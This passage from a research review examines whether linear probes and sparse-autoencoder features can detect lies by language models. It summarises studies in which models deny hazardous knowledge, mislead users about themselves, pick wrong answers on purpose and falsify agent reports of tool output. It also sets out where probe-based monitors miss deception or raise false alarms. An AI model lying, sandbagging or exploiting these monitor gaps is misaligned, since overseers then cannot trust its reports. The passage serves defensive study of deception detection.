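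Labels can therefore lead to features that control concealment. But Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information when a user instructs the model to, which is closer to keeping a confidence than to lying. The instruction also uses words like "hidden", so a feature for the topic of secrecy could respond to those words. In the *Secret Hitler* game, "secrecy in interactions" was likewise the only labelled feature that fired reliably. Features with these labels may be good at detecting talk of secrets but poor at detecting lies.

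### Probes trained on deception

Researchers can train a probe directly on raw activations from honest and deceptive responses. They don't have to name features or score their interpretability, so metrics that undercount features of form cannot affect the probe.

Such probes can be very accurate on text like their training data. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes on deceptive and honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason.

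They then estimated how many directions in the activations carry the signal by training a probe, removing the direction it used, and repeating the process on what remained. They found about 20 such directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. This somewhat supports the idea that the signal is distributed, and it could explain why steering one feature at a time failed in *The Secret Agenda*. However, anything that regularly accompanies deception in the training texts, such as a more insistent tone, would also add directions to the count.

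Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether probes work on unfamiliar lies, and whether SAE features help. They trained probes on a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for their basic probe on Gemma-2-27B. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. It indicates how much information about deception there is for a probe to find.

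| Type of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE probe could use all 131,072 features, whatever their labels, and did about as well as the probe on raw activations. So the dictionary kept most of the information this kind of probe can use. If a search by label finds less in such a dictionary, the cause is more likely to be the labels or how features were selected than the SAE.

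Both probes transferred poorly, though. They scored below chance on denials of hazardous knowledge, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the AUC was 0.13 or 0.14. Reversing the scores would give about 0.87, but an evaluator would need labelled examples to know to do that. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies in the two harm-related tests are mixed up with refusals and safety cues. A false "I don't know how to do that" looks much like a refusal, whereas the training lies were mostly ordinary conversation.

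If the lies in a probe's training set are longer, more hedged or more like a template than the honest answers, the probe may learn those differences in form. *Rift* (2026) raises this concern about its own results, even though its internal measure needs no examples labelled as honest or deceptive. In three instruction-tuned models, the measure was higher for an instructed lie than for an honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. But a monitor normally lacks the honest answer needed for this comparison. When the smallest model's answers were not paired, the measure confounded lying with uncertainty. The paper also warns that a probe that works on a new subject may be responding to a shared template.

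### Probes as monitors

A probe can also have a high AUC but a low detection rate at the thresholds a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini models working as agents with tools. For falsification, the AUC was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

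Those false alarms add up over a long task. If an honest run has 20 turns, and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

At the stricter threshold it is still 18%, about the same as the share of falsified runs that the probe catches.

The researchers had another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process the records, and applied the probe to that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe must therefore have detected something in the text, perhaps a contradiction between a tool's output and the agent's report of it, or perhaps a difference in wording. Counting hedges and function words in the same records would show how much of the result depends on style.

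None of these experiments compared the features that an interpretability metric accepts with those it rejects. An evaluator could do this by training the two probes from the matched-text audit on honest and deceptive answers to the same questions, then testing them on a new type of lie. If the probe with every feature did clearly better, the evaluator could check whether the rejected features it weighted most heavily track evasive wording, refusals or the format of the reply.
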